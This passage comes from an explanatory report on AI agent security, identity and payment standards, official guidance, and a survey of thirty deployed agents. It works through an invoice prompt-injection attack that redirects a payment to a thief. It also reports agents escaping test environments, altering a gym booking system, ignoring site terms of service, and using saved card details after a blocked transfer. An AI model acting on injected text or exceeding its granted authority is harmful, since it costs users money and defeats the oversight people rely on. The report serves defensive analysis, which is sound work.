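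The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is applying such signatures to automated visitors to websites. In the group's drafts, an agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address, so a site can verify the agent without prior arrangement. The signature shows that a request came from, say, OpenAI's agent, but not which customer the agent is serving or what that customer allowed. Few of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed sign their requests.

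Mandates for agent payments go further because the person's limits are part of what is signed. In the first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, the merchant signs the cart, and a shopper who is present then signs a cart mandate that fixes the goods and the price. A shopper who wants the agent to buy later signs an intent mandate in advance, which sets conditions such as a price ceiling and an expiry date. A payment mandate then lets the card network and bank see that an agent took part and whether the person was present.

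Suppose that on Monday the woman signs a mandate for Harris Plumbing that has a total limit of $300 and expires on Friday night. A payment system that enforces those terms would treat requests as follows.

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| $240 to Harris Plumbing on Wednesday | Accepted, with $60 left |
| A second $240 to Harris Plumbing on Thursday | Refused, since the total would reach $480 |
| $50 to Harris Plumbing on Saturday | Refused as expired |
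| $240 to a different payee | Refused |
| $240 to a thief's account under the name "Harris Plumbing" | Accepted if the system compares only names; refused if the payee must prove its identity with its own key |

The limit in the second row works only if someone tracks total spending. A rule of $300 per payment would let both payments through, and if the agent could use the mandate through two payment companies, each would see only its own $240. The last row shows how mandates could stop the attack on the invoice, because hidden text can change an account number but cannot produce the plumber's signature. That protection requires the plumber to have a key and use it, which a large online shop will manage sooner than a sole trader who emails a PDF. AP2's first version focused on card payments and left bank transfers for later, so it would not have covered an invoice paid by transfer.

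If the agent can use the woman's signing key, it can approve its own purchases, and the signature no longer shows that she agreed. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, told a FIDO conference that a password or passkey alone does not show whether the human or the agent authorised something, Biometric Update reports. iProov's open-source Human Approval and Presence Specification addresses this by relying on proof that an agent cannot supply, such as a live face. The company sells face verification, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the weakness is real. Confirmation on a separate device that the agent cannot operate would address it without a face scan.

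Mandates would also affect disputes. At the same conference, Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, said that credit card rules currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. A signed mandate would give the woman evidence that she never approved more than $300, but it could also help her bank argue that she authorised the $240 that went to the thief.

### Where the standards bodies stand

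Organisations working on these problems include the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains standards for the web; the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards; and the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which promotes identity systems that do not depend on a central provider.

| Body | Work | What it can establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | OAuth and its extensions | What a program may do at a service, and for whom | Core in wide use; Transaction Tokens in development |
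| IETF | Web Bot Auth | Which operator runs an automated visitor | In development |
| W3C | Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials | Who signed a statement about a person, agent or permission | Published for general use, not specifically for agents |
| OpenID Foundation | OpenID Connect | Who logged in | In wide use |
| OpenID Foundation | AuthZEN | Whether a separate policy system allows a request | Specification available |
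| Decentralized Identity Foundation | Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) | Which agent is acting, for whom and within what scope | A task force is refining it and building prototypes |

In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, identity standards consultant Heather Flanagan (2026) finds less direct duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. In her example, one IETF group, AI Preferences, lets publishers express how AI systems may use their content, while another, Web Bot Auth, handles authentication of the crawlers that collect it. The OpenID Foundation's group on AI identity, which published a white paper in October 2025, has also concentrated on a gap in existing identity systems. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect finer control than those systems deliver.

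The standards overlap on delegation. An OAuth token, an AP2 mandate and a KYA-OS credential can each express that this agent may spend up to $300 for this woman, but a service that can process one may not be able to process the others. The identity company Vouched donated the framework behind KYA-OS in March 2026. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) explains that it expresses delegation as signed credentials, which a stranger can verify without prior coordination. The foundation's director argues that centralised identity fails when agents work across organisations. SpruceID, which works on digital credentials, asked NIST to test this kind of design against OAuth for security, scalability and running costs.

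Such a comparison would be useful because the case for credentials depends on the setting. If the woman already has an account with the payment service, OAuth is enough and a second system adds work. Credentials are more useful in the bookkeeping example, where the parties have no common login provider. KYA-OS partly allows for this difference by accepting ordinary OpenID Connect logins at its first conformance level. It adds revocation at the second level and immutable auditing only at the third, which the foundation describes as enterprise-grade. A small shop that stops at the first level would satisfy the specification without offering the woman revocation or immutable auditing.

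### What a verified identity leaves open

Suppose every check works. The woman's agent has its own identity, a short-lived token for payments up to $300 and a signed request, but her permission doesn't specify the account. The hidden text in the invoice changes the account number, and the agent sends $240 to the thief. The payment service accepts the payment because it comes from a known agent acting for a known customer within its limit. Thakker makes the general point in Help Net Security that short-lived credentials and proxies that hide secrets from an agent do not stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has.

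Stronger identification does not close this gap, because prompt injection leaves an agent's code and model unchanged. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes binding an agent's identity to the signature of its current code and model, and checking both at every critical operation. This would catch an altered agent. It would also help with "identity drift", the identity group Kantara's term for an agent gaining abilities while its authorisation stays the same, as reported in Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. But an agent compromised by prompt injection would still pass the checks.

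An agent can also make a wrong payment when no attacker is involved. It might pay a disputed bill, or pay the right plumber for work he never finished. One reader of NIST's August post commented that a person grants authority at one moment, but the agent may later switch tools or find another way to reach the same goal. Each permission can be valid even when the agent's actions as a whole no longer match what the person wanted.

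Identity standards still help in these cases. The limit caps the loss at $300, the log records which agent acted and under what permission, and the woman can revoke its access. But to prevent the wrong payment, someone has to compare the action with her purpose, and she is the obvious person to do it. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) reports on a survey by the identity company Okta, in which only 37 per cent of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions or handle routine tasks for them. For most uses, more than half were willing if they could approve or undo an action. Yet NIST shares the concern that people click through frequent prompts. A narrow permission reduces this problem, because the agent has to interrupt her only when an action would go beyond what she has already approved.

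### The privacy cost of identifying agents

A log that ties each action to an agent and its user also records what the user does. A person can read about a disease or compare debt advisers on most websites without giving her name. If every site required proof of whom an agent serves, she would lose that anonymity when she sent an agent instead. Booth and colleagues also include tracking the origin of user prompts among the project's areas of interest. That would help the woman prove that hidden text caused her loss, but it would also give whoever holds the log any medical and financial details in her prompts.

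Under Web Bot Auth, how much a site learns about an agent's user depends on whose key signs the request. Many customers of a large provider share its keys, so a site learns only which provider the request came from, although the provider can see what all of them do. Someone who runs an agent at home and signs with her own key has no provider watching, but sites could use that key to follow her across the web because it is unique to her. She could change keys often, but sites would then have little reason to trust each new one.

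Existing standards offer some privacy protection. OpenID Connect can give each service a different identifier for the same person, which makes it harder for services to combine their records. Selective disclosure, available in one of the credential formats SpruceID recommends, lets a person prove one fact from a credential and withhold the rest. A shop could confirm that a real customer had authorised spending of up to $300 without learning her date of birth. Biometric checks are harder to justify for routine errands, because people can't change their faces if the data leaks.

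The loss of privacy from identifying an agent also varies with the task. A bank already knows its customer, so identifying her agent reveals little new information and makes a stolen payment easier to trace. Identifying an agent that reads a public web page has much less benefit and takes away the most privacy. Biometric Update reports that organisations are to apply NIST's tenets according to the risk of a transaction, which allows an agent to read the news anonymously and identify itself when it pays.

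## Official and industry safety guidance and the organisations it addresses

Protocols and identity standards define how an agent connects to services and what it may do there. A company that buys an agent still has to decide which tasks to give it, who approves its actions and what to do when it goes wrong. Government agencies and industry groups have published plenty of advice on those decisions. Most of it is voluntary, and it is usually written for organisations with security staff. It is therefore fair to judge each document by what the woman with the plumber's invoice could do with it.

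### NIST's initiative and the overlay for agents

The US government's main programme on agents began on February 17, 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn, was in charge. The initiative is a work plan with no legal force. NIST promised "research, guidelines, and further deliverables" without listing them, so it is hard to say whether the programme as a whole is late.

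So far it has produced more questions and principles than instructions. In January, before the launch, NIST asked companies about threats to agents, technical controls and ways of assessing them. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) lists hijacking, backdoors and data poisoning among the risks NIST named. The identity tenets followed in October. On November 9 NIST also published a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them (Hamin, 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). The draft is meant to inform later standards and practice guides, but none of these publications specifies which settings an administrator should change.

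NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use and many companies follow by choice. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system, adapts them and fills in values the catalogue leaves open. For example, the catalogue already includes least privilege, and an overlay could spell out what that means for an agent with access to a mailbox. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together.

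NIST published the concept paper for the overlays in August 2025 and aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline, but only for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. Pillitteri, whose team at NIST is developing the overlays, gave new dates in Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), with a draft for agents due in late summer or early autumn and final guidance by 2027. Slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) list agents as Volume D of the series, after predictive AI, generative AI and secure development. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on October 20 with the project's new name but still offered only the predictive AI outline.

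The overlay would do little for a household even if it had arrived on time, because NIST designed the series to work alongside an organisation's existing risk management programme, and the woman doesn't have one. A small firm could benefit somewhat more, since NIST invites readers to use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. The woman might still benefit indirectly if a harness maker that sells to federal agencies builds the controls into the product it sells to everyone.

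### Advice for organisations that adopt agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which appeared on May 1, 2026, is the fullest official advice on using agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and addresses government, critical infrastructure and industry. The agencies label each group of recommendations for developers, vendors or operators, so a company that only buys agents can find the recommendations meant for it.

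The agencies mainly recommend that organisations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and first consider whether they could simplify or drop the task. This is slightly at odds with the introduction, where the agencies note that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and infrastructure. They seem to be advising organisations in those sectors to keep agents away from their most important work.

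The detailed recommendations cover most of the chain. Operators should give an agent narrow objectives with explicit prohibitions, and developers should set boundaries on its planning. Filters should check what the agent reads for hidden instructions, and the agent should use only approved versions of approved tools. The advice on identity, temporary access and protected logs matches NIST's later tenets.

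One scenario in the guidance shows why the agencies want permissions checked at every request. A company's agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent relies on the permission decision it stored at start-up, it can use account functions that should have needed fresh approval. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request could have stopped the first misuse, and separating the agents would have contained the rest of the attack.

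Another confused deputy scenario involves no hidden text. An employee outside the IT department asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, which its own permissions allow.

The agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent itself, decide when an agent must ask for human approval. High-impact actions need approval in advance. For the highest-stakes actions, the agencies suggest requiring agreement among several agents as well as a person's consent. They acknowledge that oversight is difficult because agents can work faster than people can watch, and their logs can be huge and repetitive. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, also raises concerns about approval fatigue.

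The woman could follow a few of these recommendations, if her product lets her, by stating a limit, connecting only one account and insisting on approving payments. She could not run a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or keep a registry of trusted components.

On August 11, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a short notice on AI agents, after one had altered a gym's booking system to get its user into a class. The notice lists individuals and families among its intended readers. It advises individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid granting them broad access, and review, approve and monitor what they do. The agency promised more guidance for individuals. It also told businesses that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their software. Few other documents address the services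 that agents act on.

This is evidence against the claim that official guidance ignores households, but the advice is mostly to hold back. Paying an invoice requires giving an agent access to money, so on a strict reading the woman should not delegate it. If she does, the notice does not explain how to set a payment cap or find a log, and it could hardly do so for every product.

Cyber Readiness Institute's *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI for Small & Medium-Sized Businesses* supplements the institute's basic security programme. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit known for its prioritised list of security controls, has three guides for enterprises from April 2026, which cover language models, agents and MCP, according to Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*. They let security teams apply the list they already use, so they are most convenient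 for companies that have such a team.

### Why the October practices address developers

On October 16, 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they "may also apply to deployers". In a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA described the intended readers more narrowly, as those handling advanced agents before release "with reduced safeguards".

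Recent events help explain this choice. CyberScoop, cited in the same article, observed that the practices followed a summer when several leading companies reported that their models had escaped test environments. A developer testing what a model can do may switch off some of the safeguards that customers would have, so the test environment has to contain whatever the model tries.

Many of the measures are also possible only for whoever controls the model. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green summarise all ten practices in the National Law Review. According to their summary, a developer should respond to an incident by preserving the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its intermediate versions, pausing similar agents and checking them for the same failure. If the incident happened during training, the developer should recover without reinforcing the behaviour that caused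 it. A company that rents access to a model, or a person with a subscription, can do none of these things.

Under these practices, developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations in their containment. They should place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent leaves its boundary, and should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the software that monitors the agent. If they use models to check the facts of an incident, those models should come from a different family. Before restarting, they can replay the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it.

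#### The exclusion of prompt injection

The agencies built the practices around a new term, the "SI control incident". Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator placed on the task or on human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. A footnote gives prompt injection as an example of an instructed action, so injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

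A second footnote suggests the reason. An information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, as NIST already defines it, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. Security teams already have procedures for attacks, such as an attacker planting hidden text, but they had no category for an agent that leaves its task with no attacker involved. Separating the two kinds of incident should also produce clearer evidence about how often models misbehave when no one is attacking them, which is the information CAISSI and the NSA ask developers to share.

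If hidden text in the invoice leads the agent to pay a thief, the case is a cybersecurity matter because the thief instructed the payment. The case would be different if the woman had allowed only bank transfers, her bank blocked the transfer, and the agent, without instruction, found her saved card details and paid with those. This could be a control incident if it were significant enough, since the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples.

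She would see an unexpected payment in both cases, and could tell which kind of incident it was only from the log. A real case might be both if, for example, hidden instructions started a task and the agent then went beyond those instructions. A developer could also report no control incidents while many of its customers lost money to injected instructions. The definition is useful for studying models, but a count of control incidents doesn't measure how safe agents are to use.

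Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company and so has a stake in the complaint, which also needs some qualification. The practices do call on developers to create channels for outsiders to report incidents, notify parties whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines with the people responding. But developers can choose whether to accept these duties, and victims get no instructions and no means of compelling anyone to answer.

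If her agent's maker has set up such a channel, the woman could use it to report a strange payment. Some of the preparation would also help protect her against prompt injection, despite the definition, because an agent with little access can do little harm no matter who controls it.

The practices impose no legal duty now, but they may gain some legal weight. The Epstein Becker Green lawyers expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. The lawyers also call the document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents, although six agencies had published the May guidance more than five months earlier.

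#### What NIST plans for attacks

NIST intends to address attacks on agents in other work. In May it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and its November report on the workshop sets out further work. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a two-part update of SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. A compromised payment agent would presumably belong in Part A. NIST has set no deadlines for these plans.

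The workshop's findings show why the existing guide is not enough. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss a prompt injection. Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that can also reach other services. Investigators may struggle to reproduce what happened because a model can respond differently to the same input. Participants wanted contracts that give customers audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and access to evidence. Government departments and large companies can negotiate such terms, but individuals who subscribe online cannot.

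The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *AI Incident Response* in March 2026, ahead of NIST's pending update. The report follows the current version of SP 800-61 and covers the division of responsibilities between AI providers and consumers, staff training, and communication with regulators. Until NIST's update is released, response teams can adapt this report and the coalition's reports on MCP security and agent identity. None of the three has legal force, and all of them assume that an organisation has someone whose job is to respond to incidents.

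### Industry checklists and certificates

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025. Security specialists compiled it for people who build and defend agents, and nobody has to follow it. The ten risks are:

- goal hijacking;
- misuse of tools;
- abuse of identity and privileges;
- weaknesses in the supply chain;
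- unexpected code execution;
- poisoned memory and context;
- insecure communication between agents;
- cascading failures;
- exploitation of people's trust in agents;
- rogue agents.

The invoice attack would count as goal hijacking, because hidden text replaces the woman's purpose with the thief's. The payment is tool misuse, and if she had given the agent her full login, the excess access would be privilege abuse. The list helps a developer see that one attack exploits several weaknesses, each with its own fixes. The six agencies behind the May guidance recommend OWASP's material for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an attacker might proceed.

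She could use the list to ask better questions before choosing a product, such as whether the agent can run code or remembers text from old emails. She would have to trust the seller's answers, because a risk list doesn't include test results.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. To comply, it must define responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems and correct failures. An outside auditor can then certify that it does so. The standard is voluntary, although a customer can demand certification in a contract. It predates most of today's agents and covers AI in general, unlike AIUC-1, an audit standard written for agents.

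Two of the standard's controls could help an individual, one on keeping event logs and one on giving outsiders a way to report harm from an AI system. A certified harness maker that applies both should have a record of the woman's payment and somewhere for her to complain. But a company can leave out a control if it justifies the decision, and the standard doesn't set a payment limit or entitle her to see the log. As with ISO/IEC 27001, the certificate covers the company's management, not the behaviour of a particular agent.

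In its report, ITU also doubts that management alone will keep up. It predicts that companies will soon have too many agents to register each one as they do other AI systems, and suggests a leaner inventory that records basic facts such as each agent's owner, connections and data sources. It adds that protocols such as MCP and A2A still need guidance from institutions and policymakers, even where they fit existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

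### Singapore, China and the European Union

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. It recommends that these organisations assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help end users act responsibly.

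The risk assessment covers the task as well as the model. The relevant features of the task include whether the agent can write data or only read it, whether someone can reverse its actions, and whether it takes in outside material, which exposes it to prompt injection. By these measures, an agent that pays invoices from an inbox is risky even with an excellent model, because a transfer is hard to reverse and anyone can send an email.

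Singapore's framework is unusual in having a part on end users. Under this part, deployers should tell people what an agent can do, what data it can reach and whom to contact when something goes wrong. That would help the woman if her bank or harness maker followed the guidance. But "end-user responsibility" could be used to shift blame to the person with the least control, especially if she doesn't also get a working limit and a stop button.

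China's binding rules concern generated content more than actions. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have applied to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must set up a channel for complaints, and users may report violations to the authorities. Most voluntary guidance cannot offer users such a right to complain. Labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. An agent that writes text for the public can fall under these rules, but labelling its text does not limit its spending. As examples of Chinese contributions to security in multi-agent systems, ITU cites the content regulations and the payments company Ant Group's work on protecting agents while they run. Ant's work is a company initiative, and neither example is a national safety standard for agents.

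The EU AI Act is law, and breaches can lead to large fines, but it has no separate category for agents. The Act's strictest requirements apply to an agent if its intended use is on a list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or if it is a safety component of certain products. The agent's maker must then build in automatic logging, resistance to attacks and effective human oversight, including a way to stop the system.

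Those requirements are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026. The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the law delayed the high-risk duties by sixteen months for the listed uses, to December 2, 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to August 2, 2028.

The delay matters to a job applicant whose application an agent screens, but it hardly affects the woman, because paying a household bill is not on the list of high-risk uses. Her agent would have escaped the high-risk duties on the original date too. Genasci Smith and colleagues made the general point about sorting systems by intended use, and it applies more strongly to agents because a single assistant can both rank job candidates and pay a plumber.

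Other parts of the Act already affect agents indirectly. Developers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the model and do not specify how a harness maker handles payments.

The Act treats private individuals mostly as people to protect. Its definition of a "deployer" excludes anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the woman has no compliance work to do. She can complain to a market surveillance authority if she believes a company has broken the Act. A successful complaint might change the product, but it would not return her money.

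### The White House accord

In the United States, the most specific deadlines come from a voluntary agreement. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026.

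Like ISO/IEC 42001, the accord applies at the company level, but it has named participants and near-term dates. Several of the six participants develop the models inside widely used agents, so good internal controls could make many products safer, including products used by people who have never heard of the accord. The extent of the benefit depends on the minimum standards, which could require a developer to test its payment agent against hidden instructions or could cover only who reports to whom. In either case, the accord gives users nothing to configure or invoke.

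### Coverage of the seven links

The table below compares these instruments with the protocols and identity standards. "Required" means anyone who adopts the instrument or falls under it must comply. "Advised" marks a recommendation, and "optional" marks a feature or control that adopters may leave out. A dash means the instrument has no specific provision for the link. NIST's overlay for agents has no row because its controls are not yet public.

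No row is complete, which supports the claim that no single standard covers the chain. The May guidance and Singapore's framework come closest, each covering six of the seven links, all as advice. Every column has several entries, so an organisation with enough staff could combine them to get reasonable coverage. The last column has the most entries, but they concern logs, stopping, evidence and complaints, and none entitles the woman to a refund. Among the guidance documents, only the Australian notice covers the receiving service, such as her bank.

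| Instrument | Instruction | Planning | Outside material | Tool call | Authority | Receiving service | Record, stopping, redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | – | – | Required | Advised | Optional | Optional | Advised |
| A2A | Optional | – | Advised | – | Required | Optional | Optional |
| AGENTS.md | Optional | Optional | – | Optional | – | – | – |
| OAuth and its extensions | Optional | – | – | – | Required | Optional | Optional |
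| AP2 payment mandates | Required | – | – | – | Required | Optional | Optional |
| NIST identity tenets | – | – | – | Advised | Advised | – | Advised |
| May 2026 adoption guidance | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | – | Advised |
| Australian notice, August 2026 | – | – | – | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| October 2026 incident practices | Advised | – | – | Advised | Advised | – | Advised |
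| OWASP list for agents | – | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | – | Advised |
| Coalition for Secure AI reports | – | – | Advised | – | Advised | – | Advised |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | – | – | – | – | – | – | Optional |
| Singapore's framework | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | – | Advised |
| China's generative AI measures | – | – | – | – | – | – | Required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | – | – | Required | Required | – | – | Required |
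| White House accord | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

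## What a survey of thirty deployed agents found

Most of these standards are voluntary, so their texts show little about the products people use. The most detailed public record of those products is the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues released in February 2026 and revised in May. It covers 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025.

### How the researchers built the index

The researchers started with 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to meet their definition of an agent and be prominent. It counted as prominent if it drew at least 10,000 web searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or if the developer belonged to a recognised group such as the Frontier Model Forum. The public also had to be able to use it for general tasks without software engineering skills, which ruled out coding-only tools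 and developers' kits.

Twelve of the 30 agents are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five are browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, which work mostly by clicking and typing on web pages. The other 13 are business platforms, such as HubSpot Breeze and Microsoft Copilot Studio, where companies build agents for their own workflows.

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, from its price to its emergency stop, and a second person checked every entry. They relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and ran no experiments. They sent their drafts to the companies and allowed four weeks for corrections. About 23 per cent responded in some form, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

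The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The University of Cambridge's February press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198 because it predates the revision.

### Shared protocols and identification

Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP, including 12 of the 13 business platforms. Six support A2A, all of them business platforms. The woman's agent might therefore reach her mailbox through MCP, but none of the chat or browser agents in the index could have used A2A to ask a plumbing company's agent for a corrected invoice. An agent that supports MCP may also pay without asking first, since the protocol only recommends asking.

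A newer count had similar results. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) examined 22 large technology and AI companies in October 2026. Sixteen used MCP in their own products and five used A2A. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did not use A2A in their own products, although their models can work in A2A agents on other companies' platforms.

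Agents vary more in how they identify themselves to websites. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests. Seven agents have a published name and range of internet addresses that a site can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI. A bank that wanted to treat payments by agents differently would often have no reliable way to recognise them.

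### Robots.txt and agents that act for a user

A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from some or all of its pages, but the file does not block them. The developers of six of the 30 agents say their crawlers respect it, while 16 agents have no clear statement about how they behave on the web. The maker of Browser Use advertises that its agent bypasses anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

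Earlier studies reviewed in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that major AI crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, generally follow robots.txt. The dispute is mostly about agents that fetch a page because a user asked. Perplexity argues that such an agent works like a human assistant, so robots.txt restrictions should not apply to it. The argument has some merit, since the user could open the same page in her own browser without consulting robots.txt.

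*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep copies of web pages they fetch for one customer and use them to answer another's questions. A human assistant does not usually do this. The researchers tested each service by setting up their own websites, asking about pages on them and logging the visits.

The logs also showed which services read robots.txt. Anthropic's fetcher had requested the file within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. The researchers saw no such request from OpenAI's fetcher, which fits OpenAI's position that the rules "may not apply" to visits a person initiates. They could not attribute any to xAI, whose fetcher presents itself as a Mac browser and sends requests through more than a thousand networks. The test sites allowed every visitor, so the experiment could not show which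 services would obey a refusal.

An agent may read a site's rules and still not follow them. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents collect data from websites that prohibit it, a GPT agent opened robots.txt 100 per cent of the time and the terms of service 82.8 per cent of the time, but complied in only 14.2 per cent of cases. When agents gave a reason for collecting data from sites that explicitly prohibited it, the reason was usually that robots.txt allowed it, and they disregarded the terms. The results are therefore stronger evidence that agents disregard terms of service than that they disobey robots.txt.

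Websites have started to block agents. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), crawling triggered by users grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, and one large network now blocks agents by default from pages with advertisements on new domains. If such blocks mainly catch agents that identify themselves, they give developers a reason to disguise their agents.

### What developers disclose about safety

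Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks a developer evaluated, the results of those evaluations, outside testing, benchmark scores, programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual role of the user while it works | Safety entries without information |
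|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application | 12 | Directs it turn by turn or is consulted | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agent | 5 | Approves some steps or only watches | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platform | 13 | Often absent, since events such as a new email can start the agent | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Nine of the thirty agents had no documented guardrails. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with especially high autonomy, and developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them.

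The total of 135 is only a rough measure of disclosure, because one of the eight fields is for known incidents. An agent that researchers had publicly hacked would have a fuller record than an otherwise identical agent with no reported problems. The survey recorded incidents or security concerns for eight of the thirty agents, so up to 22 of the empty entries may mean only that nobody has reported a problem.

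A filled entry can also say less about an agent than it appears to. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, but its entries for risks evaluated, internal results and outside testing all cite the system card (a developer's safety report) for Opus 4.5, the model it runs on. The cited parts are relevant because they cover misuse of agents and attacks on tool use, but they do not test everything Claude Code adds to the model.

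Records of what an agent did seem more common than safety results. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) reports an audit of public documentation for 12 agent systems. Eleven capture tool outputs, nine capture file changes and seven keep structured logs. Only two document something like an evidence check before a task counts as complete, and one of those is a benchmark. For the woman, such a check might prevent her agent from reporting the plumber as paid until the bank had confirmed it.

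### Built-in guardrails and optional ones

The business platforms have the most gaps, so guardrails are not simply concentrated in products for organisations. Staufer and colleagues found that consumer agents tended to have built-in guardrails, while platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce generally offered optional modules and left customers to set them up. Seven of the 13 business platforms described options for guardrails but no sandboxing.

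Stop controls show a similar pattern. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four run autonomously without one, and three of those (HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) are business platforms. On some business platforms, a customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

This is evidence against the claim of concentration, but it's weaker than it first appears. Eight agents limit what their tools may do, and seven have defences against prompt injection. Even if all of these were chat or browser agents, each protection would be documented for fewer than half of the 17 agents in that group. Similar products also give individuals very different protection. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before a checkout and works in a virtual computer with limited network access. Once the user has started Comet, it doesn't ask for such approval,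 and the researchers found no documented sandbox.

An optional module is also more useful to a bank with security engineers than to a plumbing firm with five employees. The small firm may be worse off than the woman, because it has to make decisions that the maker of a consumer product has already made for her.

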